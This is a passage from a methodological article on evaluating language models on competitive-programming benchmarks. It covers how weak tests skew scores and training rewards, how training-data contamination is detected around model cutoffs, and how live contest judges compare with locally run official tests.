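Suppose 30% of model A's programs and 35% of model B's are correct, and the suite accepts 90% of the correct programs from each. A's incorrect programs are mostly too slow, and the suite rejects only 60% of them. B's mostly give wrong answers, and the suite rejects 85% of them. A then scores 55% and B scores 41%, even though B writes more correct programs.

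Shi and colleagues rescored several models with their added inputs:

| Model | Original pass@1 | Corrected pass@1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | −2.1 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 61.9% | 59.7% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 51.0% | 47.5% | −3.5 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash led GPT-5-Mini by 0.2 points before and trailed it by 0.2 points afterwards. Shi and colleagues present this as a sign that GPT-5-Mini's programs are more robust, but differences this small can easily arise by chance, so the swap is very weak evidence that the ranking changed. The clearer pattern is that the weakest model lost the most, as the formula predicts, since it had more incorrect programs that could pass by mistake.

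These corrections are also much smaller than AlphaCode's audit might suggest. Each of these models had one attempt per problem and solved about half the problems or more, which makes false positives much less likely than when a weak model makes a million attempts. The corrections may still be too small, because CodeHacker is not good at finding inputs that expose slow programs.

### Tests as a training reward

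Developers also use contest problems to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs and receives a reward for each one that passes the tests, which makes it more likely to write similar programs. A false positive therefore makes the model more likely to repeat a mistake, and a false negative can make it less likely to write a correct solution.

Wang and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen2.5-32B with the original CodeContests tests and, separately, with their own. A program earned +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise. They measured pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, averaging over 15 answers per problem. The new tests gave 96.5% instead of 95.8% on easy problems, 81.2% instead of 78.6% on medium ones and 34.0% instead of 32.9% on hard ones. These gains are small, and the new tests had an advantage because Wang and colleagues selected training problems on which those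 tests had scored at least 90% on both rates.

He and colleagues found a larger effect when they gave a model several attempts. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, using either TACO's tests or HardTests, and evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. Training with TACO's tests lowered its success rate on the first attempt (pass@1) from 38.5% to 37.0%, while training with HardTests raised it to 39.4%. Its pass@10 rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with HardTests.

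In Cai and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.1% on LiveCodeBench before training. Training raised its score to 26.5% with HardTests, 27.1% with CodeContests, 29.6% with the largest version of CodeContests+ and 34.6% with CodeContests-O. HardTests gave the smallest gain even though it rejected more incorrect programs than CodeContests did. It also had by far the lowest true positive rate, meaning it accepted the smallest share of correct programs, which fits the idea that rejecting correct programs can harm training as much as accepting incorrect ones. However, each of these teams found that its own tests worked best, and no independent group has repeated these comparisons with the same model and training problems.

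## Contamination by problems a model has already seen

Developers train models on the same contest archives that researchers take test problems from. A model may therefore pass even accurate tests by reproducing a program it has seen instead of working one out. Contamination means that the test problem, its solution or its explanation is in the model's training data, or that the model can look it up during the test.

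### How a contest problem reaches a model

After a round, Codeforces lets people read the contestants' programs. Users copy these programs and the editorials to blogs and GitHub. A model trained on web pages from after July 2021 may have seen the statement of the problem "Backspace", an explanation of why it helps to work from the end, and many accepted programs.

A problem's statement reveals little about the solution, because it doesn't contain the algorithm. Solutions and editorials do, and they inflate a model's score if it reproduces them. The effect probably grows with the number of copies in the training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed the Hubble experiment, in which researchers trained two models identically except that one also received documents from benchmarks. One copy of a document raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point,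 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by 40. These were question-answering tasks, so the effect sizes may differ for programs, which are longer and harder to recall exactly.

Learning from older problems that share an idea is different from having seen the problem itself. If a model solves "Backspace" because it has seen other problems that are easier to solve from the end, it has learned what contestants learn by practising, and it should do better on new problems of that kind. The distinction is less clear when the older problem is a near copy with a different story, because adapting its solution shows little about how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem.

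Reinforcement learning on contest archives is also ordinary practice, as long as the test problems are excluded from training. Otherwise, the model can learn their solutions from the rewards, even if it has never read a human one. Jha and Jha took their 315 problems from the training part of CodeContests, and all of them predate the training cutoffs of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They acknowledge that their results reflect both recall and reasoning. The failures are still informative, because solutions had been public for years and Claude passed only 28.6% of the hard problems and GPT-4o 9.5%.

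*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, adds two less obvious routes to contamination. Training data written by another model may contain versions of the test problems. Developers may also use the test to choose between versions of their own model. Suppose ten versions are equally good but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring one will score about 3 points too high on average, even though no test problem has entered the training data.

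A model with web access during the test can find solutions to problems published after its training cutoff. Copying a solution doesn't show that the model could have found the algorithm itself, so it inflates any score meant to measure that ability.

### GPT-4 on old and new problems

In March 2023 the software engineer Horace He posted that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021, but none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison on a larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on problems from before and after September 2021, when both models' training data ended.

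The Codeforces part covered 8,116 problems from 2010 to 2023. Each model wrote one program per problem, and the researchers recorded the share of tests the program passed. They also used Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually have a single number as the answer. For these puzzles, the models had to give the answer without writing a program.

For each problem, Roberts and colleagues counted how often its name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories that mention the website. If GPT-4 had learned solutions from such copies, it should do better on frequently copied problems, but only on those from before the cutoff. They tested this with a regression, fitted to each period:

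log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × difficulty + c × log(GitHub mentions)

Here p is the chance of passing a test, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of passing. The table gives the Codeforces results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds are multiplied when a variable rises by one unit, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Model and period | Problems | Odds ratio for difficulty | Odds ratio for GitHub mentions |
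|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, before the cutoff | 6,738 | 0.084 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) |
| GPT-4, after the cutoff | 1,378 | 0.204 | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, before the cutoff | 6,738 | 0.115 | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, after the cutoff | 1,378 | 0.228 | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

GPT-4's results fit the prediction, but the association between mentions of a problem and passing its tests is small. If the logarithm is natural, GPT-4 has about 1.22 times the odds of passing a test when a problem has a hundred times as many mentions, which would raise a 50% chance to 55%. On Project Euler, where GPT-4's odds ratio before the cutoff was 1.478, the same increase in mentions would raise a 50% chance to 86%. Neither model solved any of the 70-odd Project Euler problems published after the cutoff.

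Pass rates were lower on harder problems both before and after the cutoff, so memorization alone did not explain the models' results. But difficulty mattered less after the cutoff, and Roberts and colleagues looked for explanations other than contamination. They found no relationship between a problem's difficulty and its number of tests. When they analysed the sample tests and the hidden tests separately, GitHub mentions were associated with success only before the cutoff in both. They could not rule out an unknown factor that changed over time.

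Two features of the data are reasons for caution. The regression counts every test as a separate trial, and a problem can have more than 500 tests. Since a program that fails one test is likely to fail others, the true confidence intervals are probably wider than those in the table. The problems also changed, with the median length of a sample input rising from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it.

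Asking a model to recall a problem did not reveal the contamination. When Roberts and colleagues gave models a problem's number and asked for its title, the models did no better on problems with many GitHub mentions, even those released before the cutoff. A model can apparently benefit from a published solution without being able to name the problem.

### LiveCodeBench's date windows

A fixed benchmark gradually becomes unusable for this kind of comparison, because each new model has a later cutoff. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) responded by recording the contest date of every problem and planning to add new problems over time. The version in their paper has 612 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests held between May 2023 and August 2024.

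An evaluator scores a model only on problems published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not disclosed a cutoff. A fair comparison of several models uses only problems published after the latest of their cutoffs. Jain and colleagues started their main comparison in September 2023 because of the DeepSeek models. That start date left 349 of the 511 problems then available for code generation.

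The dates also let them look for contamination in the earlier problems. They divided the LeetCode problems into two-month windows of about 40 each and found that several models' scores dropped sharply around their cutoff dates. The drop was largest for the base version of DeepSeek-Coder 33B, which solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. DeepSeek's developers had also noticed higher scores on LeetCode's July and August contests. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

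Harder LeetCode problems in the autumn of 2023 could have caused some of these drops, but a large increase in difficulty should also have lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score. That model's training data ended in April 2023, before the first problem in the collection, and its results did not vary significantly from month to month.

On AtCoder problems, by contrast, scores stayed fairly stable for all the models, possibly because the training data contained fewer AtCoder solutions or the models made less use of them. The result of a contamination test on one website's problems may therefore not hold for another's.

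Jain and colleagues also found models that seemed to have specialised in short exercises like HumanEval's. The smallest instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder model scored 60% on HumanEval+ but 26% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Most models with such gaps were open models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The gaps could come from contamination by HumanEval's own tasks or from training on many similar ones, and the scores alone do not distinguish the two.

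### Web search and LiveCodeBench Pro

A date window assumes that the model's knowledge was fixed at the cutoff. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that a model with web access could find solutions or hints online even for newer problems, but they do not measure how often this happens.

LiveCodeBench Pro had 584 problems by 25 April 2025, from Codeforces, the ICPC and IOI series and some university contests. Its developers left out LeetCode because they considered its problems easier and especially prone to contamination. They copy each problem during the contest or its online mirror, before accepted programs, editorials or discussions appear. They get the tests from the organisers after the contest.

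Copying a problem early preserves a dated copy of the original, but a model with search tools could still find the editorial if tested a month later. Zheng and colleagues prevent this by running the models without tools. They still rely on dates, as LiveCodeBench does, to guard against solutions in the training data. Nine of the 20 model configurations they list have no stated training cutoff, so they checked that those models were released before the problems.

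Removing all tools also removes legitimate help. Zheng and colleagues describe how a model with a terminal can compile its program, run the sample test and compare its output with that of a slow but simple solution on small inputs. Contestants do all of this. An evaluator could allow these checks and still prevent web searches by giving the model a compiler on a machine without internet access.

### How much a small window can show

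Random variation alone can produce a large drop between two windows of 40 problems. Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 problems published before its training cutoff (60%) and 16 of 40 published after it (40%). The standard error of each score is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 40, or 7.7 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 15 points. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 11 points and a 95% margin of about 21. The 95% interval for the true change therefore runs from a fall of 41 points to a rise of 1 point.

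The table shows the margins for larger windows when a model solves about half the problems.

| Problems in each window | 95% margin for one score | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points | ±22 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points |

An evaluator needs almost 400 problems in each window to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 10 points. Jain and colleagues generated ten programs per problem, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers but does not enlarge the sample of problems. They estimate that a different selection of 349 problems would change a model's score by 1% to 2%, and the uncertainty in a single two-month window is several times greater.

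The drop in the DeepSeek-Coder base model's performance is far too large to be chance, even with only about 20 LeetCode problems a month. Smaller drops are weaker evidence of contamination, especially when researchers inspect dozens of models over many time windows, because some scores are bound to fall by luck. A drop is stronger evidence if it occurs at the model's own cutoff and other models do not show it.

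Small sample sizes also make scores imprecise when a benchmark avoids contamination by using only new problems. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the percentages for easy and medium problems are all multiples of 1/71, so each group probably had 71 problems. With that many problems, the best model's 53.5% on medium problems has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 65%.

### Other reasons for a drop after the cutoff

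Even a drop too large for chance may have a cause other than contamination. Contest problems can become harder, either for everyone or for models in particular. Zheng and colleagues found that the ratings of three leading models fell sharply in the most recent rounds. They suggested that setters might now be choosing tasks that exploit models' weaknesses, to make cheating with AI less useful, and did not blame contamination.

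The cutoff may also be uncertain. Jain and colleagues give GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023 in one place and November in another, while Zheng and colleagues list September for a later version. With two-month windows, a difference of that size can put a whole window on the wrong side of the cutoff. Developers also update models without renaming them, and the later training may include newer problems. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 was trained on a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo may have been trained on more, which would explain why its association with GitHub mentions did not disappear completely.

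Zhang and Stadie showed that performance can drop on newer questions without contamination. They gave five leading models forecasting questions about events that happened after the models' training cutoffs. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, probably because their training data was more informative about events soon after the cutoff than about events months later. This matters less for contests, because algorithms such as merge sort do not go out of date, but changes in problem difficulty can produce the same pattern.

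Zhang and Stadie prove that scores from before and after a cutoff cannot separate contamination from other effects, such as a change in problem difficulty, however many questions there are. Separating them requires outside information, such as scores from a control model whose exposure to the problems does not change at that date. Suppose the tested model's score falls from 50% to 35% at its cutoff, and the control's falls from 60% to 54%. The problems seem to have become 6 points harder, so the other 9 points of the tested model's drop are attributed to contamination. This assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models equally.

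They applied this method to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The controls were models with 2025 cutoffs, which could have seen the problems on both sides of each date. The table shows how much more each model's score fell than the controls' did between problems from the 160 days before a date and problems from the 160 days after it.

| Assumed cutoff | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 9.0 points (its own cutoff) | 1.7 points |
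| April 2024 | −5.0 points | 9.5 points (its own cutoff) |
| May 2024 | −4.8 points | 6.9 points |
| July 2024 | −5.6 points | −1.4 points |
| September 2024 | −0.6 points | −1.9 points |
| December 2024 | −2.9 points | 12.8 points |

Only the drops at the models' own cutoffs were statistically significant. Claude's larger figure for December 2024 has a confidence interval about five times as wide, because the collection ends soon afterwards. Drops at the models' own cutoffs are stronger evidence of contamination than a simple comparison of old and new problems, because a change in difficulty would have to affect each model at exactly its own cutoff and leave the controls unaffected.

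The 9 points for GPT-4o are the change in its score at the cutoff, so subtracting them from its score on all earlier problems would be wrong. Problems published just before the cutoff had little time to be copied online, so the effect on older ones could be larger.

### When no drop appears

A benchmark can be contaminated even if a model's score does not drop after its training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same algorithm still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop after their cutoffs on the original problems but not on the rewritten ones. The rewriting probably made the problems harder for the models to recognise, since it could not have removed the published solutions from the training data.

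The researchers tested this explanation with OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. They chose 40 scientific papers from that data and tested the model with two questions about each. The first asked it to fill in missing words from the abstract, and the second was composed by another model from the paper's contents. They then estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the composed ones. The wording of the question therefore affected how much the model drew on a paper it had already seen.

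Rewriting a contest problem's statement reduces the score inflation that comes from familiar wording. Comparing scores on the original and rewritten versions could show how much a model depends on that wording. But the algorithm stays the same, so a model may still benefit from having learned it from that problem's editorial. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes or make the statement clearer, and either would change the score for reasons unrelated to memory.

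These LiveCodeBench results concern models from 2023 and 2024. In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues tested six more recent model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They calculated each model's success rate on problems from a given year onwards, then moved the starting year forward. The rates changed gradually, with no sudden fall.

This method could easily miss a drop, because each point on the curve averages over that year and all later ones. Suppose a benchmark has equally many problems from each of five years, and a model solves 50% of those from the first four years and 30% from the last. The points would be 46%, 45%, 43%, 40% and 30%, which looks like a steepening decline instead of a single drop of 20 points. Whole years are also too coarse for a model whose cutoff falls mid-year.

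Zhang and Stadie tested still newer models, but on forecasting, which is a very different task. Compared with models from other developers, none of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.6 had a significant drop at its own cutoff. A second comparison, with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes were known, did find a significant drop for GPT-5.5. The result for a model can therefore depend on the control, and Zhang and Stadie warn that their tests could have missed smaller effects.

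### New and private problems

New problems remain uncontaminated only until later models train on them. LiveCodeBench Pro released new sets quarterly, but according to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the last public set covers July to September 2025. To test a model with a 2026 training cutoff on unseen problems, an evaluator must therefore collect them from contests held after the cutoff. Entering the model in a live contest avoids waiting for a new set, and each contest has new problems.

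Lesser-known contests, like those Hadhoud and colleagues used, are another source of problems, but the training data may still contain copies because participants may publish their own solutions.

Evaluators can also write problems and keep them private. Jain and colleagues proposed adding an unpublished test set to LiveCodeBench, with problems similar to the public ones, and using it to test models that developers submit. This resembles Kaggle's data science competitions, where contestants can study public examples but not the final test. SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, similarly includes private codebases, along with public ones whose licences may discourage developers from training on them.

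When problems are kept private, outsiders cannot check the statements and tests for the kinds of errors found in public datasets. Roberts and colleagues add that private benchmarks make evaluation less transparent and lead groups to repeat the same work. They also expect the protection against contamination to be temporary and expensive to maintain.

Private problems may not stay private once testing begins. An evaluator who uses a commercial model through its developer's servers has to send it the problem statements, and then depends on the developer not to train on them. Publishing a benchmark with a request to leave it out of training data offers even less protection. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, included a distinctive string of characters in every file so that developers could filter the files out, but parts of the collection still ended up in GPT-4's training data.

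Language models could supply new problems more cheaply, as Zhou and colleagues' AutoCode does. But a problem with a new story can still use an idea from thousands of older ones. That is acceptable for testing standard techniques, but if the goal is to test whether a model can find an unfamiliar algorithm, someone has to check that the idea is new as well as the wording. Codeforces testers try to do this before a round, and Zheng and colleagues rely on their check for many of their problems.

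## Live judges compared with local copies of official tests

Choosing problems published after a model's training cutoff reduces the risk of contamination, but the evaluator still needs good tests for them. Most contest sites keep their tests private. The evaluator can either submit the model's programs to the site's own judge or use contests whose organisers publish their tests, and run those tests locally.

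### How CodeElo and ProBench submit programs

CodeElo, from January 2025, and ProBench, from the following month, both use the original judges. CodeElo's 398 problems come from Codeforces contests held between 4 May and 4 November 2024. Quan and colleagues handle each problem as follows:

1. The model receives the statement in the web page's original HTML and an instruction to write a C++ program in a marked code block.
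2. A script extracts the program, and a bot submits it to Codeforces.
3. The bot reads the status that Codeforces returns. Only full acceptance counts.
4. The model has up to eight attempts. Rejections before an accepted program cost points, as in a contest, but there is no penalty for time because the researchers assume that a model answers within the first minute.

The resulting contest scores place the model among the human contestants, and the researchers infer a rating from its position.

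ProBench has 790 problems from July to December 2024, of which 446 come from Codeforces, 281 from Nowcoder and 63 from Luogu. Each model writes eight programs per problem, and Yang and colleagues submit them to the site the problem came from. They record each program's score, running time and memory use, and the reason for any rejection.

For Codeforces, they also recorded which test each rejected program failed. The first test accounted for 62% of failures for QwQ-32B-Preview, their best model, and more than 90% for Mixtral-8x22B, their weakest. On Codeforces, the first test is usually the sample from the problem statement, which an evaluator can run without the judge. If they had run the sample themselves and counted programs that failed it as rejected, they would have avoided submitting about half of QwQ's Codeforces programs and almost 90% of Mixtral's.

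### Hidden tests, checkers and the same machine

Both teams chose live judging mainly because it uses the hidden tests. Yang and colleagues say that substitute tests may lack, for example, graphs in which every node connects to a single centre, which can make a careless algorithm very slow.

A live judge also has the official checkers. Quan and colleagues found that 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems needed one. Given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 40%, which is consistent with estimates of about 25% for other collections.

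Finally, a live judge runs the model's programs on the same machines and with the same compilers as human contestants' programs, so the evaluator doesn't need to recalibrate time limits. This is strictly true only for contestants who submit at the same time as the model, because a site may have replaced its servers since the contest.

### Whether official tests have false positives

Quan and colleagues claim that their method has zero false positives and provides "absolutely correct judgments". This is true if a false positive is a program that the benchmark accepts but Codeforces would reject, because the verdict comes from Codeforces. They seem to mean this, since they also credit the USACO benchmark, which runs official tests offline, with zero false positives. But a program can pass the official tests and still give wrong output on some other valid input.

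Codeforces hacks show that this happens, but not how often it affects final verdicts. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) reports 393,382 successful hacks among about a million attempts. Most of the successful hacks made the program give a wrong answer, and about a fifth made it exceed the time limit. The count includes hacks made during contests, when programs have passed only the pretests, and many of those programs would have failed the full tests anyway.

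Better evidence comes from AtCoder. Hort and Moonen report that Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, ran extra random tests on 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems and found at least one wrong program for 43.1% of the problems. This is consistent with a low error rate, because each problem had an average of 577 accepted programs. If one accepted program in a thousand were wrong, and the errors were spread at random, about 44% of the problems would have at least one.

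The actual rate was somewhat higher. A published subset alone contains 3,043 of the wrong programs, or 0.6% of all accepted programs. If these were spread at random, they would have affected about 96% of the problems, so the errors must be concentrated on problems with weak tests.

In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that nobody had found. Their benchmark, UOJ-Bench, uses the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese site where users can hack a program even after it has received full marks. If a hack succeeds, UOJ adds it to the problem's tests and rejudges every full-score program. Users have made more than 2,000 successful hacks.

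The researchers collected 5,060 full-score programs with no known failing input and had language models search for valid inputs that would break them. With many attempts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 10% of them. This overstates the usual error rate on UOJ, because the researchers chose more programs from problems with many past hacks. Still, more than 500 programs that were wrong or too slow had passed the setters' tests and all earlier hacks.

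Errors of this size would have only a modest effect on a benchmark score. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 20.9% of ProBench's problems with one attempt. If 1% of its accepted programs were wrong, the true figure would be 20.7%, and if 10% were wrong, 18.8%. The rate could differ between model and human programs, since models may make mistakes that the setters did not anticipate.

Whether such errors matter also depends on how the verdict is used. Human contestants benefit from gaps in the official tests too, so the official verdict is the right one for ranking a model against them. It is less suitable for deciding whether a program is correct, for instance when the program will be used as training data.

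### What a live judge does about contamination

Submitting a program to a live judge after the contest does not prevent contamination, because the judge will also accept a previously accepted program that the model has memorised.

CodeElo and ProBench used recent problems to reduce the chance that models had already trained on them. When CodeElo tested a version of GPT-4o from 20 November 2024, the newest contests in its set were only a few weeks old. A model released in late 2026 could have trained on two years of published solutions to the same problems. Replacing old problems would also require submitting new solutions to the live judge for every model in the comparison.

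### Submission limits and site rules

A large experiment on a live judge puts a heavy load on a site meant for people. CodeElo's eight attempts at each of 398 problems add up to as many as 3,184 submissions per model, or about 105,000 for 33 models. At one submission a minute, that would take 73 days. Stopping after the first accepted program would have saved little, because all but two of the models solved fewer than 17% of the problems.

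Quan and colleagues chose a limit of eight attempts partly to avoid affecting other users' access. They acknowledge that this limit may make their ratings slightly too low, since contestants can submit more often. For ProBench, Yang and colleagues left out most models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, partly to keep very weak programs off the platforms. Zou and colleagues warn that evaluations with thousands of submissions can overload a site's servers.

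The sites' rules are another obstacle. Quan and colleagues say that they followed Codeforces' terms and that its rule on AI prohibits using their method during a contest. They allow it only for virtual participation, in which someone takes a past contest under simulated contest conditions. They did not release their submission bot with the paper because they first wanted to assess the risks and ask Codeforces for permission, so other researchers would have to write their own.

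Later papers describe the rules as stricter. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that Codeforces explicitly prohibits crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, on its judging interface, which would affect any bot that reads verdicts from the site. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) says that Codeforces prohibits automated submissions altogether and imposes strict rate limits. It cites earlier benchmark papers for this rather than the site's terms, so anyone planning an evaluation on Codeforces should read the current terms and get the site's permission first.

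Researchers can avoid most of these problems by working with the site. Xu and colleagues worked with UOJ and judged programs through its internal interface, which let them use the official tests, checkers and time limits without a bot that submits through the public site.

### Hidden failures and changing verdicts

A researcher who uses a live judge usually learns that a program failed, and perhaps on which test, but cannot examine the full input. This makes it hard to tell a model's mistake from a faulty test or an unusually strict time limit. Published hacks can also be incomplete. Hort and Moonen discarded 104,765 of the successful hacks, more than a quarter, because Codeforces had truncated their inputs.

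The lack of detail in a judge's feedback also limits experiments in which a model corrects its own program. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on the 2026 IOI problems, giving it either the judge's feedback or a second model's description of the suspected fault in each program. With a limit of 50 submissions per problem in both cases, the expected score was 334.6 points with the judge's feedback and 385.5 with the second model's.

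A live judge's verdicts can also change. When a hack succeeds on UOJ, programs that used to have full marks may lose them. Faster hardware can also make failing programs pass. Some programs that users had once broken no longer failed on UOJ's current machines, so Xu and colleagues had to exclude them. Repeating an experiment a year later may therefore give a different score for the same programs. Saving every program with its verdict and the date, as ProBench does with its detailed results, preserves a record of the original experiment, but a new model still can't be judged under the old conditions.

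### Running published official tests locally

Some contests publish their tests. The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) releases its problem statements, test data and official solutions, and Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) used 307 of its problems for an offline benchmark. Evaluators get strong tests without having to submit anything to a website. But according to Quan and colleagues, the benchmark has no checkers, and its timing, like that of any local harness, depends on the evaluator's machine.

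Deng and colleagues had to supply the missing parts when they set up 39 problems from USACO's 2026 contests on their own judge. Experienced competitive programmers wrote a validator for every problem, so that the judge could recognise invalid inputs, and checkers for the six problems with several valid outputs. The researchers then ran programs on the official tests and kept only those that received their original scores. They repeated the runs to check that random variation did not change whether a program was accepted. Because the 900 programs in the final set were chosen for matching their original scores, they cannot be used to estimate how often the local judge would give a new program a different verdict.

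LiveOIBench applies the same approach to more contests. Zou and colleagues collected 403 problems from 72 contests in 14 olympiads held between 2023 and 2025, with about 60 official tests per problem. They included the scoring rules for subtasks and the human contestants' results, so a model can earn partial credit and be ranked against the contestants. When an official site was incomplete, they took the missing details from other platforms.

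The local judge was checked by running the organisers' solutions on it. This can reveal a broken test or a limit that is too tight, but finding a time limit that is too loose would also require programs the contest rejected as too slow.

Because the tests and official solutions are public, contamination is also a concern. Zou and colleagues looked for it in three ways:

- They compared scores on problems from before and after each model's training cutoff and found no noticeable drop.
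- They measured how predictable GPT-OSS-120B found the text of each official solution, on the assumption that a model finds familiar text more predictable. This had almost no correlation with its score on the problem (−0.08).
- They used a plagiarism detector to compare accepted programs with the official solutions. The median similarity was 0.11 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for Grok 4 Fast, on a scale from 0 to 1.

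These results make it unlikely that the models copied official solutions. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of contamination, since a model could have reproduced a contestant's solution, or learned the algorithm from an editorial and written its own program. As a further safeguard, the researchers plan to add new problems every three to six months.

*OJBench* (2025) has 232 problems from China's national olympiad and the ICPC. It gave models their rejected programs with the error messages and asked for corrections, which is much easier with a local judge because there is no submission limit. Compile errors fell the most. Models struggled to fix programs that were too slow, since that usually requires a better algorithm. OJBench's scores are slightly less precise than LiveOIBench's because it has fewer problems.

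### Expert-checked tests for other contests

Restricting a benchmark to contests that publish their tests excludes many good problems. *AetherCode* has 456 problems from olympiads and university contests held between January 2024 and May 2025, but only a minority of these contests had released official tests. For the rest, a language-model system generated tests, and people checked the validators. Then 67 competitive programmers wrote more tests to break incorrect programs that had passed. Reviewers who each had at least three ICPC gold medals audited the results and the checkers.

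The researchers collected more than 30,000 human programs, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones for each problem. The finished tests accept all of the correct programs and reject all of the incorrect ones, for true positive and true negative rates of 100%.

As with CodeContests++, these rates are probably too high, because the experts wrote tests to break the same programs that were used to measure the rates. Even if the experts had never seen the programs, the minimum of 20 incorrect and five correct programs per problem would be a small sample. A test suite that misses 14% of incorrect programs would have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 20, and one that wrongly rejects 45% of correct programs would have about the same chance of accepting all five. Most problems have more programs than the minimum, and the expert audit adds some protection, but a fair measurement would use new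 programs with known official verdicts.

### UOJ-Bench and NVIDIA's training problems

UOJ-Bench combines features of both approaches. Its 672 problems have official tests, checkers and time limits on the site's own machines, and its hacks provide evidence of where the original tests were weak. Deng and colleagues also set up a copy of the judge and reproduced the original outcomes for 1,525 of the benchmark's programs, so the benchmark can be used without the public site. However, all of these programs contained a known fault, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the copy would reject correct programs.

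Contamination is a greater weakness for measuring problem-solving. UOJ makes every user's submissions public, and the data collection ended in September 2025. A model with a later training cutoff may have seen many accepted programs for each problem. Xu and colleagues also used a language model to translate the statements from Chinese into English, which could have introduced errors that the original contestants did not face.

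NVIDIA built a much larger collection to train models, gathering 22,000 problems from online platforms and 16 families of contests (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). An automated system packaged each problem with its statement, limits, any available official tests, auxiliary files and reference solutions.

They checked that, on each package, known correct programs got the expected score and known incorrect ones failed. They also ran new programs written by GPT-OSS-120B, which could reveal faults that the stored solutions did not, such as a missing file or a program that the local compiler could not handle. They removed any problem with inconsistent verdicts.

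For reinforcement learning, the researchers identified 4,000 problems with reliable tests and removed 781 that took more than 300 seconds to judge when the tests ran one after another. This reduces the compute needed for training, but it may remove some of the best problems for testing how efficient programs are. A problem with 150 large tests that each run for 2 seconds already reaches the 300-second limit. A benchmark that used the same filter could therefore underestimate how often a model's programs are too slow.

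Third-party restrictions prevent NVIDIA from releasing the full collection, so outsiders cannot check its verdicts or use the same problems. But they can copy the method, and checking with both correct and incorrect programs would strengthen benchmarks such as LiveOIBench.

### Checking a local judge against the original

An evaluator can also run most programs locally and submit only a small sample to the original judge. Li, Shen and colleagues did this for *InteractBench*. For each problem, they first compared their local verdicts with the official ones on 15 accepted and 15 rejected human programs. They also made small changes to existing programs to create 15 faulty ones, all of which the local version had to reject. Human experts had to correct the local version of 31 of the 322 problems.

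They then submitted up to five model programs per problem by hand to the official sites, where the rules allowed it, and checked that the verdicts matched the local judge's. This required at most 1,610 submissions, while the full experiment produced 51,520 programs. A sample of 1,610 is large enough to detect a fault that affects the whole benchmark, since it would contain about 16 disagreements if the local judge were wrong about one program in a hundred. Five submissions are too few to show that any particular problem is sound, because they would reveal a 1% error rate only about one time in 20.

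### Comparing the four methods

Entering a live contest is the only way to test a model before anyone has published solutions, but it is also the hardest method to organise and provides few problems at a time. Ficek and colleagues ran a system on the six IOI 2026 problems during the contest, without internet access and under the contestants' limits of 50 submissions per problem and one per minute. They used up to 760 GPUs at once, and the organisers did not supervise the run.

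The live run cannot be repeated, but the same model can attempt the problems again later without contamination, as long as nobody has trained it further and it has no internet access.

| | Public offline tests | Official tests run locally | Submission after the contest | Live entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test strength | Varies widely; substitute tests often miss slow programs | Strong, but researchers may have to write missing checkers | Strong, with official checkers; some wrong programs still pass | Strong, with official checkers; some wrong programs still pass |
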